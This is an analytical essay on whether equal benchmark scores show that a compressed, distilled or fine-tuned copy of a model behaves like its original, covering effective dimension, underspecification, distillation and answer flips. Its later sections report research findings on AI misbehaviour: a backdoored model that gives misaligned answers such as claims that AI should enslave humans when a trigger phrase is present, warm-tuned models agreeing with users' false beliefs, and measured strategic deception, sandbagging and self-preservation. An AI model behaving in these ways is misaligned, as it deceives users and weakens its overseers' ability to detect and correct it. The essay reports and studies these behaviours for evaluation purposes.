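The 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, span coding, mathematics, knowledge, agents, images and writing. Across 49 leading models, the benchmarks have an effective dimension of 7.12. This suggests that more varied tests cover more independent directions, though the figure is less than a quarter of the number of tests.

### How much a low effective dimension hides

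Wang tries to calculate how different two models with the same scores could be. Adapting an argument from the X-ray problem, Wang represents each model's capabilities as a convex body in a space of many dimensions, and each benchmark score as the width of that body in one direction. If two bodies have widths within ε of each other in m directions, the part of their difference that lies in the suite's d effective dimensions is at most ε + C·R·m^(−1/(d−1)), where R is the radius of a ball that contains both bodies and C is a factor that grows slowly with d and m. At an effective dimension of 5, halving the second term takes about 16 times as many benchmarks.

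The formula assumes that a model's capabilities form a convex body, and it isn't obvious that they form a body of any kind. Wang replies that convexity is a cautious assumption, because without it the possible differences could only be larger. A more serious problem is that, with real data, the formula gives a limit higher than the largest possible difference, so it rules nothing out. For the stronger half of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Wang calculates a limit of 21.2 standardised units and compares it with a gap of 0.17 between the top two models. But R is 5.05 there, and two bodies inside a ball of that radius can't be more than 10.1 apart. The limit is also too high to rule anything out on the other two leaderboards to which Wang applies the formula.

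The preprint also includes a simpler experiment that doesn't rely on the geometry. Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks into two sets of six and ranked the 148 stronger models on each. The top model differed between the two sets in 92% of 500 such splits, and on average 2.83 of the top five models differed.

This is weaker evidence of hidden differences than it sounds, because the top two models were only 0.072 standard deviations apart. When scores are that close, almost any change of tests will produce a new leader. If the two halves had nothing in common, the leaders would differ in more than 99% of splits, and the two top fives would share about 0.2 models on average, but they actually shared about 2.2. The rankings from the two halves therefore agreed quite well on the group of strong models, but poorly on which model came first.

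No one knows how many dimensions capability has in total. Wang's estimates run from 6 to 184. The lower estimate is the smallest value the method allowed, and the higher one comes from extrapolating the rate at which the eigenvalues shrink. Because this range is so wide, we can't convert a suite's effective dimension into a percentage of capability covered.

### Predicting one test from others

A defender of benchmark comparisons can argue that a low effective dimension helps their case, because a few tests are enough to predict the rest. On this view, if twelve tests cover only two or three independent directions, a thirteenth will probably add little, and a copy that matches its original on the twelve will probably match on the thirteenth too.

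There is a fair amount of evidence that this works for capabilities. In Wang's 12-test suite, a regression on five summary scores from the other eleven benchmarks explained 90% of the variance in scores on MMLU, an older exam-style benchmark. Wang also compared model rankings from accuracy tests, people's votes in head-to-head comparisons, and AI judges. The rankings correlated at 0.75 on average, although each comparison used only 10 to 31 shared models. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, cite a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which one general factor explained 66% of the variance in scores. They also cite an analysis of 29 models that found three factors.

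Sha and Zhao found that four of the six Open LLM benchmarks nearly reproduce the full ranking. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.943, which means that about 97% of pairs of models stay in the same order. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the four scores are also part of the six-score average. The worst choice of four still kept about 88% of pairs in order. The overall leader ranked only 441st on MATH, a set of competition problems, though that is still in the top tenth.

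How useful such predictions are for judging a copy depends on how large a score difference still counts as a match. BBH and MMLU-Pro are the most closely related pair of benchmarks on the leaderboard. Suppose scores on both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, and treat the 0.96 as an ordinary correlation. If two models have the same BBH score, the difference between their MMLU-Pro scores will have a standard deviation of 10 × √(2(1 − 0.96²)), or about 4 points. With a tolerance of five points, about one in five such pairs of models will fail to match on MMLU-Pro.

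Scores on MATH correlate at about 0.5 with scores on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. On the same assumptions, 68% of pairs of models that match exactly on MATH differ by more than five points on MuSR, compared with 72% of pairs picked at random. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore almost useless for certifying a match within five points, though it is respectable by the standards of social science.

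Predictions that are good on average can also include large errors. For random pairs of models, Wang's method predicted the difference in MMLU scores with a mean error of 0.34 standard deviations, but the largest error was 1.99. An evaluator interested in copies in general might accept the mean error, but one approving a single copy would have to allow for an error as large as the maximum.

### What a population of models can't reveal

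These correlations describe a particular population of models, so they contain no information about a trait that doesn't vary within that population. Suppose every tutor on the market refuses to tell a pupil where a classmate lives. Every tutor then gets the same score on a test of this, so the standard deviation is zero and the analyst can't standardise the scores. The test drops out of the calculation and has no effect on the effective dimension. But a supplier who fine-tunes a new tutor on records from a school office might produce one that gives out addresses, and the correlations among the earlier tutors would not have predicted this.

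Petrova and Burden's study tested 24 models on 904 scenarios. All 24 models received the same score on 27 of the scenarios, and the researchers removed these before looking for common factors. That is reasonable in a study of how existing models differ, but an evaluator who used the same rule to shorten a test suite for copies would remove the tests of traits that every earlier model shared.

The correlation between two tests can also change sign from one group of models to another. Among 188 better-known models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR, although across all 4,576 models it was about +0.5. Much of the reversal comes from the mix of model sizes. The full leaderboard has many very small models that do badly on both tests, which raises the correlation. Among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters in the smaller set, those that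 did well on MATH tended to do worse on MuSR.

A copy usually differs from its original in other ways than two unrelated models differ from each other. A quantised model, for example, has as many parameters as its source and learned from the same data. To predict how quantisation affects an untested trait, an evaluator would want to know whether quantised models that lose points on one test also lose points on another. Leaderboard correlations don't show this, because they are between the scores of different models and could be high even if the losses were unrelated. A quantised copy is probably still much more like its source than an unrelated model with the same scores would be, but the evidence for that is how the engineer made it rather than its scores.

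### From capabilities to dispositions

Most of the evidence so far is about what models can do. The school also cares about what its tutor tends to do, for example whether it flatters pupils or gives in to pressure. Petrova and Burden's study is the most direct evidence on whether such dispositions are correlated. Its scenarios cover 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, privacy protection, strategic deception and acceptance of correction. Many of the scenarios put a model under pressure over several turns, with conflicting instructions or simulated tools. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the responses from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its scores correlated at 0.84 with human raters' average scores.

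The results support predicting untested behaviours from tested ones more than one might expect. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95% were positive, and their mean was 0.54. The first direction explained 60.2% of the variance, with an eigenvalue of 22.28, and the second explained 7.8%. The first eigenvalue alone puts the effective dimension below 37²/22.28², or about 2.8. For unrelated scores, Sha and Zhao's formula gives an effective dimension of about 15 for a matrix of this size. Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's general score might predict its untested behaviours.

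The general score predicts some behaviours far better than others. A behaviour's loading on the first direction is its correlation with the general score, and the square of the loading is the share of variance they have in common. Strategic deception has a loading of 0.963, so it shares 93% of its variance with the general score. Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, has a loading of 0.232 and shares about 5%. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on sandbagging, which leaves little variation to predict. Self-preservation has a loading of −0.113 and shares about 1%, so a copy that matched its original's general score could have almost any score on self-preservation. Petrova and Burden interpret the minus sign as a tension between self-preservation and general alignment, but with only 24 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.5 and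 0.3.

Capability scores predict dispositions less well than dispositions predict one another. For 19 of the models, the general alignment score correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. That leaves 48% of the variance in alignment unexplained, so two models with the same index would still typically differ in alignment by about 70% as much as two models picked at random. Even if Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 had had equal benchmark scores, we could have inferred rather little from that about their conduct. The correlation with capability also varies between dispositions. Petrova and Burden cite the MASK benchmark, whose developers found that honesty did not correlate with general capability.

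The study has fewer models than behaviours, which rules out some of the standard checks, and Petrova and Burden say that the general factor may not be stable. They add that the behaviours may go together only because developers train for all of them at once. If so, the correlation reflects how companies have built models so far, with those that put more work into safety getting better scores on most of the 37 behaviours. A customer who fine-tunes one of these models for a narrow purpose isn't training for all the behaviours at once, and might change one without changing the others.

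### When a score measures something other than its label

Two tests can also correlate for reasons that have little to do with the traits they are named after, the simplest being that they share questions. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind analysis that found 78 questions in common between two MMLU subjects, clinical knowledge and college medicine. A model's scores in the two subjects will therefore agree to some extent, whatever it knows about medicine.

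Researchers often give language models personality questionnaires written for people, and report that one model is more anxious or more agreeable than another. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested whether the scores reflect these traits or only a habit of choosing one end of the scale. The study gave 56 models a 300-item inventory of five traits, with every item in a fresh conversation, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people.

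The method relies on pairs of opposite statements. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. An anxious person should agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. Let m be the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's level of the trait and b the bias towards agreeing. The average answer is then F = θ + b on the first kind of item and R = 2m − θ + b on the second. Solving for the two unknowns gives

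θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who answers 4 to the first kind of item and 2 to the second has θ = 4 and b = 0. A model that answers 4 to both kinds has θ = 3, the midpoint, and b = 1. If a questionnaire contained only items of the first kind, both would score 4, and a researcher might conclude that the model matches the person in neuroticism.

The same equations can be used to test a whole population. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, so the two will be negatively correlated. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. The other four traits showed the same contrast. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% between people.

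Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones. The ten proprietary models, the most capable in the study, were less biased than the open ones but more biased than people as a group. Models may still have stable dispositions. AI Evaluation Digest mentions another preprint in which six models had to divide a fixed budget of points among 12 behavioural traits, so they couldn't agree with everything. Their profiles were stable and distinct.

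A shared bias makes items correlate just as a shared trait does, so it can raise both the correlations between tests and the usual measures of reliability. Petrova and Burden support their general factor with a very high internal consistency (Cronbach's α of 0.978). Their scores come from judged conversations, so a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items would not explain this. But a judge that gave higher scores to a certain style of answer could have a similar effect if some models wrote in that style in every scenario. The agreement with human raters makes this less likely, unless the raters favored the same style.

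Including opposite statements doesn't remove every bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models shift their answers towards socially desirable ones, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they work through a questionnaire and apparently detect that it is a test. A model whose answers are biased towards calmness will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. The equations above would then give low neuroticism and no bias.

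A label can also cover several traits. According to a preprint summarised in AI Evaluation Digest, sycophancy is a group of separate tendencies, such as going along with a mistaken belief and trying to please a particular person. The school's test of how often a tutor praises wrong working might detect only one of these. A copy could match the original on that test and still be quicker to abandon a right answer when a pupil says her father, a mathematician, disagrees.

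## How a copy comes to differ where it was not tested

The usual copying methods determine the copy's behaviour on only some inputs. On the others, its behaviour depends on accidents of training, on what the training examples happened to show, and on how the model's learned behaviours are connected.

### Arbitrary choices in training

A neural network usually starts with random weights and trains on its examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Training the same network on the same data with a different seed produces different weights, but usually almost the same score on held-out data, which are examples from the same source set aside for testing.

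D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* how much models with the same score on held-out data can differ. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on that data. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations.

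Their simplest example has two unknowns. In a standard model of an epidemic, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β per day and stay infectious for L days on average. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/L, and early case counts determine only that rate. If it is 0.2 per day, both β = 0.3 with L = 10 and β = 0.7 with L = 2 fit the data. But the first pair predicts that 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. A computer that searches for the best fit will return one pair or another depending on where the search started.

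For large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed or a similarly minor choice. They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then ran stress tests, which probe one aspect of behaviour on specially chosen inputs. If the only problem were that the training data didn't suit the new inputs, every run should fail in much the same way. Stress-test scores that differ widely between runs therefore suggest that training did not determine this behaviour.

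One case study used 50 training runs of the image classifier ResNet-50, each with a different random seed, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The runs averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If those scores are roughly normally distributed, about one pair of runs in seven differs by more than five points on pixelated images, although practically any two runs score about the same on ordinary ones. The seed mattered much less for some other distortions, such as altered brightness, where the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

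Another case study looked at gender stereotypes in the language model BERT. The researchers trained BERT from scratch with five random seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models all did this about equally well, and their judgements correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.90.

For the stress test, the researchers had each model score how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and took the difference between the two scores. They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the percentage of women who work in each one. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, so some relied on the stereotype far more than others. A model's accuracy on the main task was a poor predictor of how much it relied on the stereotype.

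The same study gives evidence on whether copies that do badly on one untested trait also do badly on others. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the five BERT models for another task, again 20 times each, and ran a dozen stress tests on the resulting models. Scores on tests of the same weakness, such as two tests with misspelled words, correlated at about 0.8. Most of the other correlations were 0.3 or lower. So among models made by the same procedure, a good result on one stress test was usually weak evidence of a good result on a test of a different weakness.

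Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, produced such differences deliberately. They trained several models together on the same data, with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features of the input. In one task, which involved answering questions about photographs, three models gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions while using different parts of the pictures. Teney and colleagues conclude that held-out scores can't identify the model that will do best on other kinds of data without further assumptions.

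They also propose measuring underspecification as the share of all possible models of a given type that fit the training and validation data well but nearly always disagree with one another on data of another kind. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for the yes-or-no tasks they discuss, since at least two of any three models must give the same answer to any question. A workable version would require disagreement on a smaller share of the inputs.

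These models are small and old by current standards, but the effect persists in newer ones. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a language model six times, each with a different random seed, on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a public collection of other recordings. The version with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

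The seed also affected how unequally the system served different groups of speakers. Ginjala and colleagues tested every combination of three seeds and three settings for how coarsely the model summarises the audio. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and the coarseness for 8%. For gaps between age groups and between genders, the coarseness mattered more. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's influence but did not remove it. These estimates come from only a few runs, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

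Other recent work suggests that the problem is less severe in ordinary language modelling. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes, and found that training generally went much the same way whatever the seed, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models with different seeds give to each next word. After diverging, larger models grew more alike again late in training, while the smallest never did. However, models agreed more reliably on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and words with more content, and most questions that a customer cares about depend on the latter.

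### Imitating what the original shows

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that distilled students often failed to match their teachers even on the training inputs, where one might expect the closest match.

In one experiment, the student was an image classifier with the same design as its teacher, so it was large enough to copy the teacher perfectly. The teacher labelled 70.5% of the test images correctly, but the student gave the same label as the teacher on only 77% of the test images. In other experiments, the students scored higher than their teachers, so they could not have been perfect copies.

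Even 77% may overstate how much the student learned from its teacher, because two good classifiers will agree on easy images anyway. To check this, Stanton and colleagues trained other students to imitate an unrelated teacher. When each teacher was a group of networks, these students often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as its own students did.

The researchers then tested whether the student differed from its teacher because it had seen too few examples. With more examples, a small network that reads handwritten digits came to agree with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. For a larger network and harder photographs, extra artificial images raised agreement on the test images, but it stayed below 80%, and agreement on the training images fell to 95%. Heavier alterations to the training images reduced agreement on them to as little as 60%. Longer training didn't solve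 the problem either. In the experiment with identical designs, 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images from 79% to 83%.

So the training method failed to find weights that reproduce the teacher, although such weights existed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later reported a similar result for image classifiers. Students with the same design as their teachers never fully agreed with them, however much training data they had.

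This kind of mismatch can arise in more ways with language models, because a reply has a style and a line of reasoning as well as a final answer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on replies from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the imitations as competitive with ChatGPT, but tests of particular skills showed that fine-tuning had closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT on tasks that the training replies didn't cover heavily. This makes sense because every reply displays ChatGPT's tone and layout, while a given fact may appear in one reply or in none.

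That result is now dated, and distillation does pass on skills when the training examples cover them. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks and found that distillation raised the average performance of the smaller ones by up to 10%. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a student's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.01) with how closely its written reasoning resembled the teacher's. The main measure of similarity was overlap in wording, which would miss a student that reasons the same way in other words, but a second measure, meant to capture meaning, gave nearly the same ranking.

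Conversely, a student can pick up habits that no score rewards. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such habits in 18 models from eight companies. The models acted as customer-service agents and used software tools to carry out requests, such as cancelling a flight. To cancel a flight, an agent has to call the cancellation tool, but some agents also look up the reservation first to double-check it.

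The researchers counted a tool as mandatory if every model that succeeded at the task had used it, and as optional if only some had. They then measured how often each model matched the reference model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its choices about optional tools. Leaving out the mandatory tools removes agreement that arises only because the task has one correct solution. An agent that double-checks its work and one that doesn't would get the same mark on a test that records only success or failure, if both succeeded.

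In its reasoning mode, Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, made the same optional choices as the reference model 82.6% of the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.1, which comes from the same company as the reference model, was slightly lower, at 81.0%. This comparison doesn't establish that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on Claude's outputs. Without the reasoning mode, Kimi-K2 agreed on only 70.2% of choices, so changing one setting moved the figure by 12 points. The lowest figure for any model was 68.1%, so even dissimilar agents agree on most optional choices.

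A controlled experiment gives better evidence that habits transfer. Yang and colleagues distilled a student model from a known teacher and found that the student's overall pattern of tool use moved towards the teacher's and away from another model's. On simpler measures, the student became more similar to both models, presumably because it was becoming more competent in general.

Habits of speech and habits of action don't necessarily transfer together. Across the models, similarity in wording had a correlation of 0.49 with similarity in tool use, so the two measures share only about a quarter of their variance. A customer who finds that a new agent sounds just like the old one has learned little about whether it will check a reservation before cancelling it.

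### Repairing the scores

Engineers often train a compressed model a little further to recover the points it lost on tests. How fully this restores its overall behaviour depends on how many aspects of that behaviour the tests measure.

Suppose compression changes the behaviour of the school's tutor from (0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5), where the coordinates are again multiplication, division, fractions and praise for wrong working. The average of multiplication and division falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and fractions from 0.7 to 0.6. The smallest correction that restores both scores adds 0.2 to each of the first two coordinates and 0.1 to the third, giving (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5). The copy now matches the original exactly on both tests, but its distance from the original falls only from 0.45 to 0.33. It still praises wrong working two and a half times as often as the original.

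In general, let d be the change in behaviour and M the matrix of test weights, with k independent rows. The smallest correction that restores every score removes the part of d that lies in the measured subspace,

r = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹Md,

and leaves d − r, which lies in the null space. These two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem |d − r|² = |d|² − |r|².

If d is equally likely to point in any direction, each of the D perpendicular directions accounts for 1/D of its squared length on average. With 100 dimensions and 10 independent scores, the measured subspace therefore accounts for 10% of the squared length and the null space for 90%. After the repair, the copy has perfect scores, but the difference is still about √0.9, or 95%, of its previous length. In individual cases it is usually between 90% and 98%. To halve the length, the engineer would need to restore 75 independent scores,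 since √(1 − 75/100) is 0.5.

This calculation assumes that the change has no preferred direction and that the engineer makes the smallest correction that works. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Compression might weaken nearly all of a model's skills together, and further training to repair the tested ones might strengthen them all together again, including many that nobody tested. Capability scores on leaderboards are strongly correlated, which makes this plausible for capabilities, though less so for a trait like flattery.

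An engineer who compresses a model in twenty ways and keeps the version that loses the fewest points on the test suite is selecting for changes that the suite can't detect. Almost all of the remaining difference between the copy and the original may then be in behavior the suite doesn't measure, even before any repair.

The speech experiment gives some indirect evidence that more training on the same material won't reliably make untested behaviour match. When Ginjala and colleagues trained for three passes through the audiobooks instead of one, the error rate on held-out audiobooks didn't change, but the spread between seeds in the ethnicity gap grew by a factor of 1.2, measured over four seeds. The evidence is indirect because the extra training wasn't a repair, as the models had no lost points to recover.

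### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning a model for a narrow purpose can change its behaviour well outside that purpose. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the term "behavioural coupling" to mean that training a model to show one behaviour also brings out another. They cite two well-known cases, one involving insecure code and the other a warmer tone. In their own experiments, they study couplings that stay hidden until someone trains the model further.

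In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the user asked for ordinary code and the reply contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

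The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. The same kind of code had no such effect when the users in the training examples said they needed it for a computer security class. One explanation is that the model had learned something more general than a way of writing code. Secretly giving people unsafe code is malicious, while a teacher supplying it on request is not, so training on the secret behaviour may strengthen whatever in the model represents a malicious character. Hahm and colleagues started from a similar hypothesis about characters and found that they could create new couplings by training models on documents about fictitious characters.

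Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models to reply more warmly, using conversations rewritten in a warmer tone but with otherwise the same content. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Models fine-tuned in the same way for a cold tone didn't deteriorate like this, so fine-tuning itself probably wasn't the cause.

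This could happen at the school if a supplier made the tutor friendlier because pupils found it curt. The friendlier tutor might score the same as the original on a multiplication test but still agree with an unhappy pupil that 6 × 7 is 44.

The usual tests would have revealed much more in some of these studies than in others. Standard capability benchmarks barely changed in the warm models, so a customer who looked only at those would have seen a match. The differences appeared when the researchers added a feeling or a mistaken belief to factual questions. The insecure-code model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a standard refusal test would have given little warning. A few open questions about its wishes would have revealed the difference, but few customers would think to ask a programming assistant those.

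A tester could have found other differences in data they would already have. Stanton and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement on the same test images, so anyone who compared the answers image by image would have noticed the mismatch. This kind of comparison also detects the flips that compression causes. In the speech study, Common Voice was freely available, and one extra test on it would have shown that the six versions weren't equivalent.

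In the hardest case, Betley and colleagues deliberately trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger phrase. The model again gave misaligned answers to the open questions, but only when the phrase was present. A test without the phrase would have missed this, however many questions it contained.

### When a shared origin keeps copies close

One could object that in most of these experiments, researchers either looked for differences or created them. A quantised model has nearly the same weights as its source, so there is no obvious reason for it to behave very differently on questions outside the test suite.

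The best support for this comes from Stanton and colleagues. After failing to improve the student in other ways, they set its starting weights to λ times the teacher's final weights plus (1 − λ) times random ones. With λ at 0.25 or below, the trained student disagreed with the teacher on many of the training images. With λ at 0.375, it reached nearly 100% agreement. They picture training as moving downhill through a landscape of possible weights, where a student that starts close enough to the teacher reaches the same valley and one that starts further away gets stuck in another.

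The teacher's final weights are what matter here. When the researchers instead gave the student the random weights from which the teacher had started, agreement on test images was 77%, the same as with unrelated random weights. Starting training from the same point is therefore not enough to make two models close copies. A quantised model starts from the original's final weights and usually gets little further training, so the defence works best for this kind of copy.

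Fine-tuned models, such as the insecure-code and warm models, also start as exact copies of their originals, but their training may then move them away. The six versions of the speech recogniser started with identical weights and trained on the same recordings in different orders, yet they ended up as much as 8.57 points apart on Common Voice. How far a copy moves from its original depends on what the further training rewards and how long it lasts. In Stanton's experiment, the training kept pulling the student towards the teacher's answers, which fine-tuning for a new purpose doesn't do.

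D'Amour and colleagues also tested an image classifier whose 30 versions all started from one set of pretrained weights. On average, two of these versions gave different labels to 6% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 16% for two of the ResNet-50 runs, which shared no starting weights. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the figures were 25% and 51%. The versions with a shared start therefore disagreed much less often, but they were also larger and more accurate, which by itself would make them agree more. On photographs with altered contrast, however, their scores varied more than those of the ResNet-50 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8.

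There is less reason to expect two models to be similar if all they share is a company. Yang and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same family scored 5.9 percentage points higher on similarity of tool use than pairs from different families. This resemblance is real but modest, about half the gap in optional tool choices between Kimi-K2 with and without its reasoning mode.

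## Comparing answers and output distributions instead of scores

A tester can shrink the null space without adding questions by comparing the two systems' replies to each question, or the probabilities behind those replies.

For example, 1,000 coordinates can describe a system's results on a test of 1,000 questions, each recording whether the system gets one question right. The total score is a single weighted sum of these coordinates, so two systems with the same score can still differ in 999 independent directions. If their results also match on each question, they cannot differ in any of the 1,000 coordinates, but they can still differ on any other input.

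### Flips that cancel out in the score

Suppose that the original and the copy each get 700 of the 1,000 questions right, but not the same 700.

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The scores are the same, but there are 120 flips, which means the result changed on 12% of the questions. With these scores, there could be anywhere from 0 to 600 flips, since the copy's 300 mistakes could all fall on questions that the original got right. Two systems whose mistakes were unrelated would have about 420 flips. This copy is therefore much more like the original than an unrelated system with the same score, but a user would still notice many changed answers.

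A more careful statistical test of the scores doesn't reveal the flips. In the usual significance test, the tester assumes that two scores are equal and looks for evidence against it, so a short test often shows no difference only because it is short. In an equivalence test, the tester instead assumes that the true difference is at least as large as a set tolerance, here 2 points, and looks for evidence that it is smaller.

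The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the copy is at least 2 points worse than the original and one of the hypothesis that it is at least 2 points better. Rejecting both hypotheses at the 5% level establishes equivalence within the tolerance. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2.

For our copy, the observed difference is 0. Only flips contribute to its uncertainty. When they balance, the standard error is the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of questions, which here is √120/1,000, or about 1.1 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, or about ±1.8 points, so the copy passes.

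Adding questions makes the score comparison more precise, but it doesn't make the test more sensitive to flips. With 10,000 questions, even a copy with the maximum flip rate of 60% would pass, because its interval would be only ±1.3 points. Passing is the correct result for accuracy, which does match within two points. A tester who cares about individual answers needs a separate limit on flips, such as 5%, which this copy would exceed.

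### Flips in compressed models

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared six ways of quantising a language model on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, but as many as 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only one method, which stored the weights at 8 bits and kept the model's intermediate values at 16, produced almost no flips. Removing layers from the end of a model barely changed accuracy at first, but flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed.

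The balance between the flips is surprising because a multiple-choice question with four options has only one right answer, so we would expect random disturbances to spoil more answers than they repair. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. An answer with a small margin changes easily, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. On the exam-style benchmark MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. After 4-bit quantisation, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed.

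This can't be the whole explanation if changed answers move to the remaining options at random. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the same method changed 12.8% of right answers and 19.9% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers had been right, 64 of those would become wrong and only a third of the roughly 100 changed wrong answers would become right, so the score would fall by about three points. To keep the fall within one point, more than half of the changed wrong answers would have to become right. That is plausible, because quantisation mostly swaps a model's first and second choices, and when the first choice is wrong, the second may often be right. Dutta and colleagues also report that usually more than a third of changed wrong answers become right.

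Whether flips matter to users is harder to establish. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. The largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43 out of 10. Its 8-bit and 4-bit versions, made with a method that had kept MMLU accuracy within 1%, scored 7.06 and 7.02. Some of their replies were plainly worse. When a user asked for only books published after 1980, the 4-bit version included some from 1954.

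However, the grades are noisy. One compressed version of a smaller Llama 2 model scored 0.35 points higher than its original, a change nearly as large as the largest model's drop. All six compressed versions of the largest model scored lower than the original, which is harder to attribute to noise, though the original may have happened to get an unusually high grade. Dutta and colleagues describe flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not make a copy worse for a given use.

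More recently, Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, found that a converted model passed an equivalence check even though many of its answers had changed. Rane converted the image classifier ResNet-50 to 8-bit precision with ONNX Runtime, a common tool for running models efficiently, and compared it with the source model on 7,854 photographs. The conversion corrected 102 mistakes and introduced 114. Accuracy changed by −0.15 points (95% interval −0.51 to +0.22), well within Rane's tolerance of one point. But the converted model labeled about 320 photographs (4.07%) differently. About 100 of those changes were from one wrong label to another, which affects neither accuracy nor the count of flips.

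Many of these changes occurred where the source model gave its top two labels similar probabilities. In a typical example from another conversion of the same classifier, the source model gave a dog a probability of 0.14 of being a golden retriever and 0.12 of being a cocker spaniel. The converted model ranked cocker spaniel first, with 0.16. The direction of such changes can also be arbitrary. Engineers set the scale for 8-bit rounding by running the model on a small sample of inputs, and when Rane repeated the ONNX conversion with a different sample, the two converted models disagreed on 3.44% of the photographs. An engineer who wants to know whether a conversion is unusually bad therefore needs to compare several conversions of the same kind.

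Close calls change most easily, so a tester can find differences more easily by choosing inputs where the original's decision was close. Before making any conversion, Rane selected the 200 photographs with the smallest margins from a separate pool. One 8-bit conversion changed the labels of 51 of these, compared with 10 of 200 random photographs. The selected photographs revealed changes in all 40 converted image models that changed at least 0.5% of labels in the full test. Rane had also predicted that small margins would locate the changes for every 8-bit method, but the prediction failed for two networks designed for phones, because the conversions had damaged them so badly that many confident answers changed too.

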